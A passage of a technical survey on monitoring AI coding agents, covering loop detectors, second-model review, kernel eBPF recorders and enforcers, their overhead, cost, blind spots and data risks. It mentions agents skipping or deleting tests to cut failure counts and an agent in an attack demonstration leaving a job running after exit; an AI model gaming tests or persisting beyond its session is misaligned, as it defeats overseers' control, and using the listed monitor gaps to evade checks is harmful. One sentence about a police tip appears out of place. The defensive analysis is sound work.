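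*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 coding-agent runs on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software issues. It defined the "failure signature" of each failing output as its first error line, converted to a standard form. A signature recurred in 45 runs, including 36 of the 50 that succeeded, so a harness that stopped every run at its first repeated error would have ended most of the successful ones. About half of all spending came after the first repeat, and more than half of that went to runs that later succeeded.

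### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an operator raises an alarm whenever an agent runs the same command three times. Let *s* be the share of runs that are truly stuck, *r* the share of stuck runs the rule catches, and *f* the share of healthy runs it flags by mistake. Then:

precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

The 85% from the Haiku runs is a reasonable estimate of *f*, although a few of those runs may have been stuck. If 2% of runs are stuck and the rule catches all of them, then out of 1,000 runs it flags 20 stuck ones and 833 healthy ones, so its precision is about 2.3%.

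The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates, still assuming that 2% of runs are stuck and that the rule catches them all.

| Rule | Healthy runs flagged | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command three times | 85% (Haiku runs) | 853 | 2.3% |
| Same error line twice | 72% (36 of 50 successful runs) | 726 | 2.8% |
| Same command and same full output, several times in a row | 10% (assumed) | 118 | 17% |
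| A still stricter rule | 2% (assumed) | 40 | 51% |

Comparing outputs helps because when an agent is making progress, its test usually fails differently after an edit. But the comparison has to be strict, because matching only the first error line, at any point in the run, is barely better than matching the command.

Even an exact repeat of a call and its result is weak evidence that an agent is stuck if it happens only once. In tests of six models, Chen and colleagues found that an average of 59.5% of runs with at least one such repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. About two in five runs with a repeat succeeded. Harder tasks may cause both the repeats and the failures.

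An operator can still use an alarm that is right one time in six if the response takes little effort, such as sending the agent a message or looking more closely at the record, but the alarm would be a bad reason to kill a run. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) takes this approach. It notes that successful runs repeat steps too, and treats repetition as a sign that the agent may need help rather than as a mark of failure.

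### Signals of progress

In the following invented example, two agents each edit `dates.py` before every run of `pytest tests/test_dates.py`.

| Test run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 tests fail, wrong month | missing package |
| 2 | 3 tests fail, wrong month | missing package |
| 3 | 3 tests fail, wrong year | missing package |
| 4 | 4 tests fail, wrong year | missing package |
| 5 | all pass | missing package |

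The crude rule flags both agents at the third run. A monitor that also tracks the failing tests and the error messages finds something new from agent A in runs 2, 3 and 5, and nothing new from agent B after run 1. If it flags an agent only after three test runs in a row without improvement, it flags B at run 4 and never flags A. Each signal can mislead, so the monitor shouldn't rely on any one alone.

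**Changed files.** The monitor can hash the project's files after each step and compare the result with every earlier hash. A return to an old hash means the agent has undone its own work. *TIDE* (2026) similarly measures loops in recorded runs by hashing the state of the agent's environment, but it counts steps as a loop only when the agent completes the same cycle twice in a row.

The monitor should leave caches and logs out of the hash, because they change with every test run. It will still mistake agent B for an agent making progress, because each of B's edits produces a new version of `dates.py`. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) labels an edit "survived" if it persists to the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write to the file overwrites it. These labels are better evidence of whether an edit was useful, but they come too late for a live monitor.

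An agent that makes no edits is not necessarily stuck. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one test eight times in nine steps without an edit, filtering the output differently each time to diagnose two errors. Claude Code failed eight times to run a Django test before it inspected the project and found the right command. A third agent reran one test suite 22 times and a single test 18 times without another edit, until its step budget ran out and the task failed. Counting test runs since the last edit would separate the third agent from the first two, but three examples are too few to set a threshold.

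**Fewer failing tests.** The monitor reads the number of failures from the test output, keeps the lowest so far and counts the runs since that minimum last fell. The number can fall without any progress. If an edit breaks `dates.py` so that Python can't load it, `pytest` may report one error where it used to report twelve failures. An agent can also delete or skip a test. Recording the names of the tests that pass and comparing only runs of the same tests is safer. The number can also rise during a sound repair, which may break several tests before it fixes them, as in agent A's fourth run.

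**New error messages.** A signature like the one Li and colleagues use lets the monitor recognise a repeated error even if the line numbers have changed. But two different problems can share a first line, so the monitor can miss progress from one to the next. An agent can also keep producing new signatures without making progress if it breaks a different part of the program each time.

For searches and file reads, the monitor can check whether a result contains text that earlier results did not. The rule-based detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) includes a related test for an agent that rereads the same material without making an edit. Checking for new text can miss a stuck agent, because timestamps make an old result look new and an agent can keep finding new but irrelevant pages for hours. It can also flag an agent that is making progress. For example, three empty searches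 for a database setting add no text, but they may establish that the project has no such setting.

### Memory, time and length

The monitor can get some evidence from resource use without reading the output. Zheng and colleagues found that each retry left some memory unreleased, and this accumulated over successive retries to 502 MB in the worst case.

A monitor can read the memory use of the agent's control group between tool calls. If that level keeps rising, each attempt is leaving something in memory. Peak memory is less useful because it mostly reflects which command ran. In these runs, the harness used a steady 185 MB or so, and commands such as test runs raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. The peak had almost no correlation with the number of conversation rounds (below 0.11).

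Memory that builds up over repeated attempts may belong to a development server the agent needs, or it may be file data that Linux has cached and can release. But a loop of web searches may barely increase memory use. Memory growth is better for predicting a crash than for identifying a stuck agent, since the fifth attempt may exceed a memory limit that was adequate for the first and be killed.

Run length helps identify stuck agents in some projects but not in others. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, failed attempts on the plotting library Matplotlib took 45 turns, compared with 20 for successful ones. On the documentation tool Sphinx, the figures were 36 and 31, too close for any turn limit to separate them. Their controller therefore sets a separate threshold for each project, multiplying a high percentile of the turn counts from earlier successful runs by a safety margin.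 If nine out of ten successful runs finished within 30 turns and the margin were 1.5, the controller would examine a run more closely after 45 turns.

### Review by a second model

No fixed rule can determine whether an edit was a sensible response to an error. Some harnesses therefore have a language model review the record, but limit how often because each review uses tokens.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, combines the two methods. Its code includes a service that monitors for repeated tool calls and sentences (Google, 2025). The service also tracks the number of turns since the user's prompt, the interval between checks by a language model, and the turn of the last check. It can therefore make simple comparisons continuously and have the model review a long run only every so many turns.

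koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, a detector from another project that copies part of this design, gives Gemini CLI's threshold as five identical calls in a row. After the first detection, the harness sends the agent a message suggesting that it step back. After the second, it stops the run.

Google's declaration doesn't say how many turns pass before the first model check or how long the interval between checks is, and the copied threshold of five may be out of date, so operators would need to check the values in the version they run. Gemini CLI (2026) lists 0.64.0, released on 13 October 2026, as the latest stable version. In June, Google replaced the program with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users, so its settings no longer apply to them. A settings reference hosted by Mintlify lists loop detection as on by default and session turns as unlimited. With those settings, no turn limit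 would stop a loop that the detector misses.

koda_core has no model check, and its code shows what that leaves out. One of its automated tests simulates an agent that reads a file, edits it and runs the tests 20 times over, and requires the detector to stay silent. This protects a normal repair. It also means that agent B could continue until it reached a separate cap of 200 iterations, which the user can extend.

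Li and colleagues describe a fuller version of the same sequence. After each tool call, a rule checks for repeated failure signatures, frequent errors or a run that has passed its turn threshold. A language model reviews the run only if the rule fires. It receives a short digest of recent commands, edited files and errors, and judges whether the agent is stuck or working on something hard. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the controller sends the agent a summary of what it has tried and asks for a different approach. The controller ends the run if the pattern returns and the model reaches the same verdict.

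A model that always answers "making progress" could keep a hopeless run going, so the controller can also stop a run regardless of the model's answer. It does this when the run is well past its threshold and shows constant re-editing, frequent errors and a repeated failure signature all at once. Across five combinations of harness and model, the controller cut average costs by 18.4% to 30.9% on 277 SWE-Bench tasks, with similar success rates. It also removed unused tools and gave the agents notes about each project, so the savings do not measure how well it recognised loops.

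Reviews can also run on a timer instead of waiting for a trigger. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for agents that operate graphical programs by clicking and typing. In its triggered system, one small classifier looks for stuck behaviour, another looks for completed milestones, and a larger model steps in when either fires. On a set of desktop tasks, this system succeeded 58.2% of the time at $0.05 per task, compared with 55.1% at $0.07 for reviews at the best of three fixed intervals. On web tasks the gap was wider, 58.8% against 52.5%, and the triggered system was again cheaper. An occasional scheduled review may still be worth paying for, because it can find a loop that no rule covers.

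AgentSight used a second model to diagnose a loop in a research agent that Zheng, Yu and colleagues built with CrewAI and GPT-4o mini. The agent called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight's monitors flagged the unusual resource use in the record of model calls and passed the record to the second model, which identified the cause as a persistent tool error that the agent was not adjusting to. A rule that flags identical calls would also have caught this loop, but the second model's explanation lets an operator know to fix the arguments rather than wait. The researchers report no false-alarm rate and no other loops.

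### Do leading harnesses ship a detector?

According to notes in koda_core's code, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and "trust the model". If so, their users depend on turn and spending limits, which are often unset. The claim is unconfirmed, and the notes include no evidence for it. They are also wrong that no harness compares calls over a window of recent steps, since Crush does.

Some leading harnesses, including OpenHands and Gemini CLI, have loop detectors that are on by default. Cursor also has one. In a forum post titled *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user reported that Cursor had cut off an answer containing an internet address written in binary. According to the reply, the detector had mistaken a long row of zeros for a loop. OpenClaw includes a detector, but its main part is off by default, so an operator has to check the settings as well as the list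 of features.

### Tests on labelled runs

To measure a detector properly, researchers need runs labelled as stuck or healthy by a method independent of the detector. No published study appears to report precision and recall on such labels for coding agents that run shell commands. Hou and colleagues report precision, but for faults in source code rather than for stuck runs. Chen and colleagues label loops with the exact-repeat rule itself, so their figures can't show whether that rule is right.

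The closest test is by Wei and colleagues. Their classifier for stuck agents uses the agent's last few actions and its stated reasons for them. On held-out data from one agent, it had a precision of 91.0% and a recall of 92.0%. The labels came from a language model rather than from people, and when the researchers ran that model a second time, its new labels matched the original ones only slightly better than the classifier's output did. They had also discarded cases where repeated labels disagreed, which probably made the test easier.

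The precision is high partly because stuck behaviour was common in the data. The reported figures, including the accuracy of 93.9%, imply that about 36% of the samples were stuck and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the healthy ones. If only 2% had been stuck, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 27%.

Recall can also be misleading. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested language models as judges of 400 recorded runs by a customer-support agent, some with a deliberately inserted fault. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, so it could not detect four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. Its recall for these types still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it flagged fault-free runs just as often.

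When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it found every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs. These were single faults rather than loops, but the result suggests giving a reviewer the agent's actions and not just its closing message. A hundred clean runs are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. By Mohammadi's estimate, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 2% of runs were faulty, only 36% of flagged runs would be faulty. To show by the same method that a detector flags fewer than 1% of healthy runs, an operator would need about 370 healthy runs with no false alarms.

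## What monitoring costs to run and maintain

Kernel monitoring usually slows an agent by a few per cent. At a thousand runs a day, that slowdown costs much less than having people review the alarms. Someone also has to keep the monitor compatible with new kernels and harnesses, keep its rules up to date and protect the prompts it captures.

### How much recording slows an agent

Zheng, Yu and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 4.4 seconds (3.4%) to a 128-second repository exploration task, 1.1 seconds (4.9%) to a 23-second code-writing task and 0.3 seconds (0.4%) to a 92-second compilation. The mean increase was 2.9%. The paper's headline figure of less than 3% describes only this mean, and two of the three tasks exceeded 3%.

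The documentation for AgentSight 0.2.11 labels this figure CPU overhead, but it is based on completion time. The two can differ because a monitor can use an idle processor core without delaying the agent.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a different machine with five runs per setting. They also tested their own monitor, AgentLoupe, which labels each model interaction and passes the label to the processes, files and connections that the interaction influences. The table shows the extra completion time in both studies.

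| Monitor | Exploring a repository | Writing code | Compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, original test | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight, repeated test | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe, recording only | 1.7% | 3.1% | −0.1% |
| AgentLoupe, with labels | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's mean overhead in the repeated test was again 2.9%, although the results for individual tasks changed. Much of the variation probably comes from the model, whose response time and number of turns differ between runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues estimate that one model turn takes 2 to 10 seconds, so a single extra turn in one of the three code-writing runs could explain most or all of AgentSight's 1.1-second overhead. The −0.1% result is also noise, since recording cannot make a compilation faster.

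Compared with recording alone, passing labels on added 2.8 percentage points of overhead to exploring, 4.9 to writing and 7.8 to compiling. Bao and colleagues describe compilation as the task that minimises this overhead, but it had the highest in their own measurements, probably because a compilation starts many processes and handles many files.

Agent-Warden, which marks processes and regular files but not network connections, had lower overhead. Cui and colleagues found that it increased completion time by 0.2% to 3.5% on two processor types, and processor time in the kernel by 0.6% to 3.7%.

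### How much rule checking slows an agent

ActPlane both tracks labels and checks operations against rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues measured its overhead on a replay of 68 recorded tool actions and on a build of the Linux kernel with 24 parallel jobs. With 32 rules loaded, the replay took 1.9% longer and the build 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

The figures differ because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which leaves ActPlane little to check, while a kernel build starts processes and opens files continuously. Operators should expect a figure nearer the first if their agents mostly edit small projects, and nearer the second if their agents compile large programs.

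Zheng, Wu and colleagues also timed single operations. The table lists the median times in microseconds, and the last column shows the added time with 32 rules, in seconds per 10,000 operations.

| Operation | No ActPlane | 32 rules | 100 rules | Added per 10,000 operations, 32 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 48.94 | 74.05 | 69.33 | 0.25 s |
| Exec | 248.30 | 314.86 | 317.03 | 0.67 s |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 6.92 | 13.40 | 0.06 s |
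| Write | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.005 s |
| Connect | 0.58 | 1.98 | 3.17 | 0.01 s |

Starting 10,000 processes would therefore take about 0.9 seconds longer, including 0.67 seconds for exec. File opens can add more because programs make so many. If each of the 10,000 processes opened 100 files, the million opens would add 6.3 seconds with 32 rules and 12.8 seconds with 100 rules. On a machine with many cores, parallel jobs share this delay, so the build would lengthen by less.

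All these measurements exclude the delay caused when a rule fires. When ActPlane interrupts an agent, the agent usually needs at least one more model turn to respond, and a turn of 2 to 10 seconds takes longer than the checks on 10,000 process starts. A badly written rule can therefore slow an agent more than all the checks do.

### The delay before a command takes effect

CARE makes each command wait for a decision. Liu and colleagues measured a mean delay of 2.32 milliseconds with the language model that CARE uses in its last stage, and 0.34 milliseconds without it. The median with the model was 0.24 milliseconds, because fixed rules decided most cases and only 23 of the 549 commands reached the model. The difference between the two means implies that those 23 commands waited about 47 milliseconds on average.

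Guards that sent every command to a model took between 17 and 460 milliseconds per command. Over a run of 200 commands, CARE would add about half a second, and the slowest of these guards would add about 92 seconds. Liu and colleagues ran the models on their own machine with four H100 graphics processors. An operator who calls a model over the internet should expect longer delays.

Sistla and colleagues give no latency figure for Tether. They acknowledge that `strace`, which traces each command's system calls, has significant overhead and slowed their experiments, and some replays reached a time limit. They suggest replacing `strace` with a faster tracer, such as one built on eBPF, and compiling the policy checker, which the prototype runs through Lean's evaluator. Until someone measures a faster version, an operator cannot assume that Tether is fast enough for interactive work.

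Because Tether runs each command before judging it, a refusal late in a ten-minute build also wastes almost ten minutes of computing.

### Event volume and storage

A single complex command can make thousands of system calls, according to Sistla and colleagues, so monitors discard or combine most of them. Tether groups reads of unmodified system directories, because a command that lists only the top-level directory could otherwise produce hundreds of actions. AgentSight filters events in the kernel and then merges related ones, which cut 521 events to 37 in the prompt-injection demonstration.

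Bao and colleagues recorded 165 and 126 log entries in two short attack demonstrations with five model interactions each, or about 25 to 33 entries per interaction. A large build could produce far more.

Prompts can take up more space than kernel events, because every request repeats the conversation so far. A run of 50 model calls that starts with 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each turn sends 1.725 million input tokens, of which only 59,000 are new. At four bytes per token, storing every request in full takes 6.9 MB, compared with about 0.24 MB for only the new text.

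To save space, AgentLoupe keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured message, and it flags the ones it shortens. The last request in this example is about 236 KB, so AgentLoupe would lose part of it if the harness sent it in one piece.

### A monthly estimate

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 such runs a day for 30 days. Each run takes ten minutes and produces 1,500 kernel events, or 30 per model call, at 1 KB each. The assumed prices are $0.20 an hour for a machine, $0.10 per GB per month for storage, and $75 an hour for a person's time.

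The ActPlane study provides a 2026 figure for estimating the price of model review. Zheng, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write 607 rules, which took about 1.9 million tokens and cost about $17, or roughly $9 per million tokens, input and output combined. That rate may be too high for reviews, because a review produces only a short verdict and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. An operator can get a better estimate by using the current price of the chosen model.

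If merging reduces the events as much as it did in AgentSight's demonstration, the 1,500 events become 107. At 250 tokens per event, plus 3,000 for the instructions, the user's request and the verdict, one review uses about 30,000 tokens, compared with 378,000 without merging. The last assumption is that the strict repetition rule described earlier flags 118 runs in every 1,000.

| Item | Amount in 30 days | Cost |
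|---|---|---|
| Extra machine time, at 3% | 150 hours | $30 |
| Kernel events | 45 GB | $4.50 |
| Every model request in full | 207 GB | $21 |
| Model review of flagged runs, merged events | 106 million tokens | $960 |
| Model review of every run, merged events | 900 million tokens | $8,100 |
| Model review of every run, unmerged events | 11.3 billion tokens | $102,000 |
| Human review of flagged runs, five minutes each | 295 hours | $22,000 |

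Machine time and storage costs are negligible under these assumptions, and would still be if either were several times higher. The cost of review depends mainly on how many runs the first rule flags and how much of each trace the reviewer reads. The cruder rule that flags 853 runs in 1,000 would raise the cost of reviewing flagged runs from about $960 to $6,900 if a model reviews them, and from $22,000 to $160,000 if people do.

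Reviewing unmerged events could cost more than running the agent. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the agent's 1.725 million input tokens cost as much as 225,600 tokens at the normal price. At the same price per token, reviewing unmerged events costs 68% more than the agent's input, and reviewing merged events costs 13% as much as the agent's input.

Model review also takes time. AgentSight runs it asynchronously so the agent does not have to wait, but the agent may have finished before the verdict arrives. If a review must prevent an action, the agent has to wait for the verdict.

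### Keeping the monitor compatible

A kernel monitor can stop working after an operating-system update. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane 0.1.8 on Linux kernel 6.17 but not on 6.8 or 7.0. Their reference sensor, Tracee, ran on closely related 7.0 kernels, which suggests that the fault lay in ActPlane's programs and not in eBPF generally.

A monitor can load successfully and still be unable to block operations. On the 6.17 kernel, ActPlane ran through tracepoints, a type of hook that its design uses to report operations and kill processes. Blocking an operation requires a different type of hook. Operators who rely on blocking should therefore test a forbidden action on every kernel version they use.

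AgentLoupe uses a feature that arrived in Linux 5.17, and its hooks are written for x86-64 processors. Cui and colleagues maintain two ways of storing Agent-Warden's marks because one of them needs a facility that some kernels lack.

Supporting several operating systems multiplies the work. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues (2026) note in *KrakenGuard* that eBPF also exists on Windows and several BSD systems. But a monitor written for Linux's process and file hooks still needs equivalent hooks on each of them.

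Monitoring tools also need maintenance when harnesses change. AgentLoupe identifies prompts and responses by keywords near the start of OpenAI's and Anthropic's messages, so a new message format could require new keywords. In AgentSight 0.2.25, according to eunomia-bpf, users had to supply the location of Claude Code's program file to attach to a running session. In version 1.0.2, according to its documentation, `record` finds programs, encryption libraries and container processes automatically. This moves the work from users to AgentSight's maintainers, but users still have to install the updates.

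A broken probe may produce no data, so the operator should run a known command after every update to the kernel, harness or monitor and check that it appears in the record.

### Writing and tuning rules

Zheng, Wu and colleagues paid $0.028 for each rule they generated with a model, and they estimate that a software engineer would cost about $11 per rule. Generating all 607 rules took 34 minutes, and only two needed a second attempt to compile.

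A rule that compiles can still be too broad, so a person should check it. If checking a rule takes a tenth as long as writing one, the check costs $1.10, about 40 times as much as generating the rule.

Rules may also need to change while the agent works. In a test on 21 coding tasks, the agent responsible for policy submitted 110 rule changes, about five per task. If each change cost as much as a new rule, five changes in each of 1,000 daily runs would cost $4,200 a month.

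CARE's results suggest which rules need the most attention. Removing the 16 rules that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand lowered its detection rate from 75.91% to 69.09%. Removing 92 rules based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lowered it only slightly more, to 68.18%, so a public catalogue does not remove the need for local rules. Without the analysis built on its list of command names, CARE detected only 42.27% of dangerous commands, so the list needs updating when an operator adopts new command-line tools.

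Tether's policy has 24 rules, plus lists of exempt paths and approved hosts. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to revise it repeatedly, testing each version on recorded runs. For comparison, they note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux access-control system, took about five years to develop. Each new task may also need its own file labels and list of permitted hosts.

Operators can reduce disruption by setting a new rule to report violations without blocking them for the first week or two, though they still have to read the reports.

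### Privileges and captured secrets

A kernel monitor has so much access that it becomes a serious risk if an attacker takes control of it. Since version 5.8, Linux has offered the `CAP_BPF` permission for loading eBPF programs, so a monitor does not need every administrative power. But Patel and colleagues explain that a process with this permission and `CAP_PERFMON`, which allows performance monitoring, can observe any other process and read arbitrary memory. Linux cannot confine `CAP_BPF` to one container.

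A process with sufficient privileges can also alter the tables that other eBPF programs use, so a second privileged tool could corrupt a monitor's records while the monitor keeps running. The agent and its containers should have none of these privileges, and the operator should keep the number of privileged tools small.

Two mechanisms narrow the access. A privileged service can use a BPF token to let another program use only certain types of eBPF programs and tables, but the token doesn't restrict which data those programs and tables can reach. KrakenGuard, a trusted loader, checks every path through an eBPF program and refuses to load the program if it breaks a written policy. The check usually takes less than 30 seconds and runs once, before the program starts, so it doesn't slow event handling.

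The captured data also needs protection. eunomia-bpf warns that AgentSight's logs and databases can contain prompts, responses, file paths, headers and network destinations. Prompts include any files the agent has read, which may hold passwords, and headers can carry the key that the harness uses to call the model. A process record can also expose a secret that someone typed as a command argument.

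By default, AgentSight's `record` command stores sessions in a database on the same machine as the agent, so the data is not sent elsewhere. A separate account should own the database, so that an agent running as the ordinary user cannot read secrets from earlier sessions. If a second model reviews the traces, its provider also receives them, unless the operator runs the model locally. In either case, the operator should remove known passwords and keys before the review.

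Deleting data early limits what a thief could steal, but it can also destroy evidence. In one of Bao and colleagues' demonstrations, an agent installed a scheduled job that ran after the agent exited. If the monitor had already deleted the prompt, an operator could trace such a job to a session but not to the request that led to it. Detecting and reporting the false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months, longer than a 30-day retention period.

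One compromise is to keep prompts and responses for two weeks, keep process records and sandbox exemptions for 90 days, and preserve everything from a run that raises an alarm. At the estimated volumes, 90 days of kernel events would occupy 135 GB and cost about $13.50 a month to store, so the reason to delete data is its sensitivity rather than the cost of storage.

### Three set-ups compared

The simplest set-up uses the harness's own logs, a repetition detector and limits on turns and spending. An operator can add a kernel recorder, and then a system that evaluates effects and stops forbidden ones. Each column in the table includes everything to its left.

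| | Harness logs and bounds | Plus kernel recording | Plus effect-based enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loops | Detects repeated calls and stops runs at their limits | Also shows whether repeated calls change files | Can also refuse a repeated harmful effect |
| Unsandboxed commands | Shows requests and approvals to leave the sandbox | Shows which restrictions each recorded process had | Can also stop some forbidden effects of an exempted command |
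| Main gaps | Actions that bypass the harness's tool calls | Events without a hook, and work inside separate services | Effects without a hook or a suitable rule, and harm that depends on meaning |
| Added running time | Not measured, but simple comparisons are negligible | 0.4% to 4.9% for AgentSight | 1.9% to 8.4% for ActPlane when no rule fires, unknown for Tether |
| Privileges | Ordinary user | Root or specific kernel permissions | The same for ActPlane, with the power to stop processes |
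| Upkeep | Thresholds and log formats | Kernel versions, encryption libraries and sandbox profiles | Rules, exemptions and review of refusals |
| Data at risk | Commands and results, and prompts if logged | Also processes, destinations and decrypted model traffic | Also labels that identify sensitive files |

Any operator can run and maintain the first set-up, and it provides most of what is needed to detect a runaway loop. It is a poor choice for detecting unsandboxed execution, because the harness records the policy it was meant to apply, which may differ from the one actually applied. Kernel recording is worth the extra work when agents run without approval on machines that hold credentials or can reach production systems. If those machines do not run Linux, it may be easier to run the agents in a Linux virtual machine and monitor them there.

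Enforcement makes the most sense for a short list of actions that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting backups or uploading customer records. A short list takes less time to check and maintain, and is less likely to interrupt legitimate work. It also runs faster, since ActPlane's delay on each file open roughly doubled as the number of rules rose from 32 to 100.
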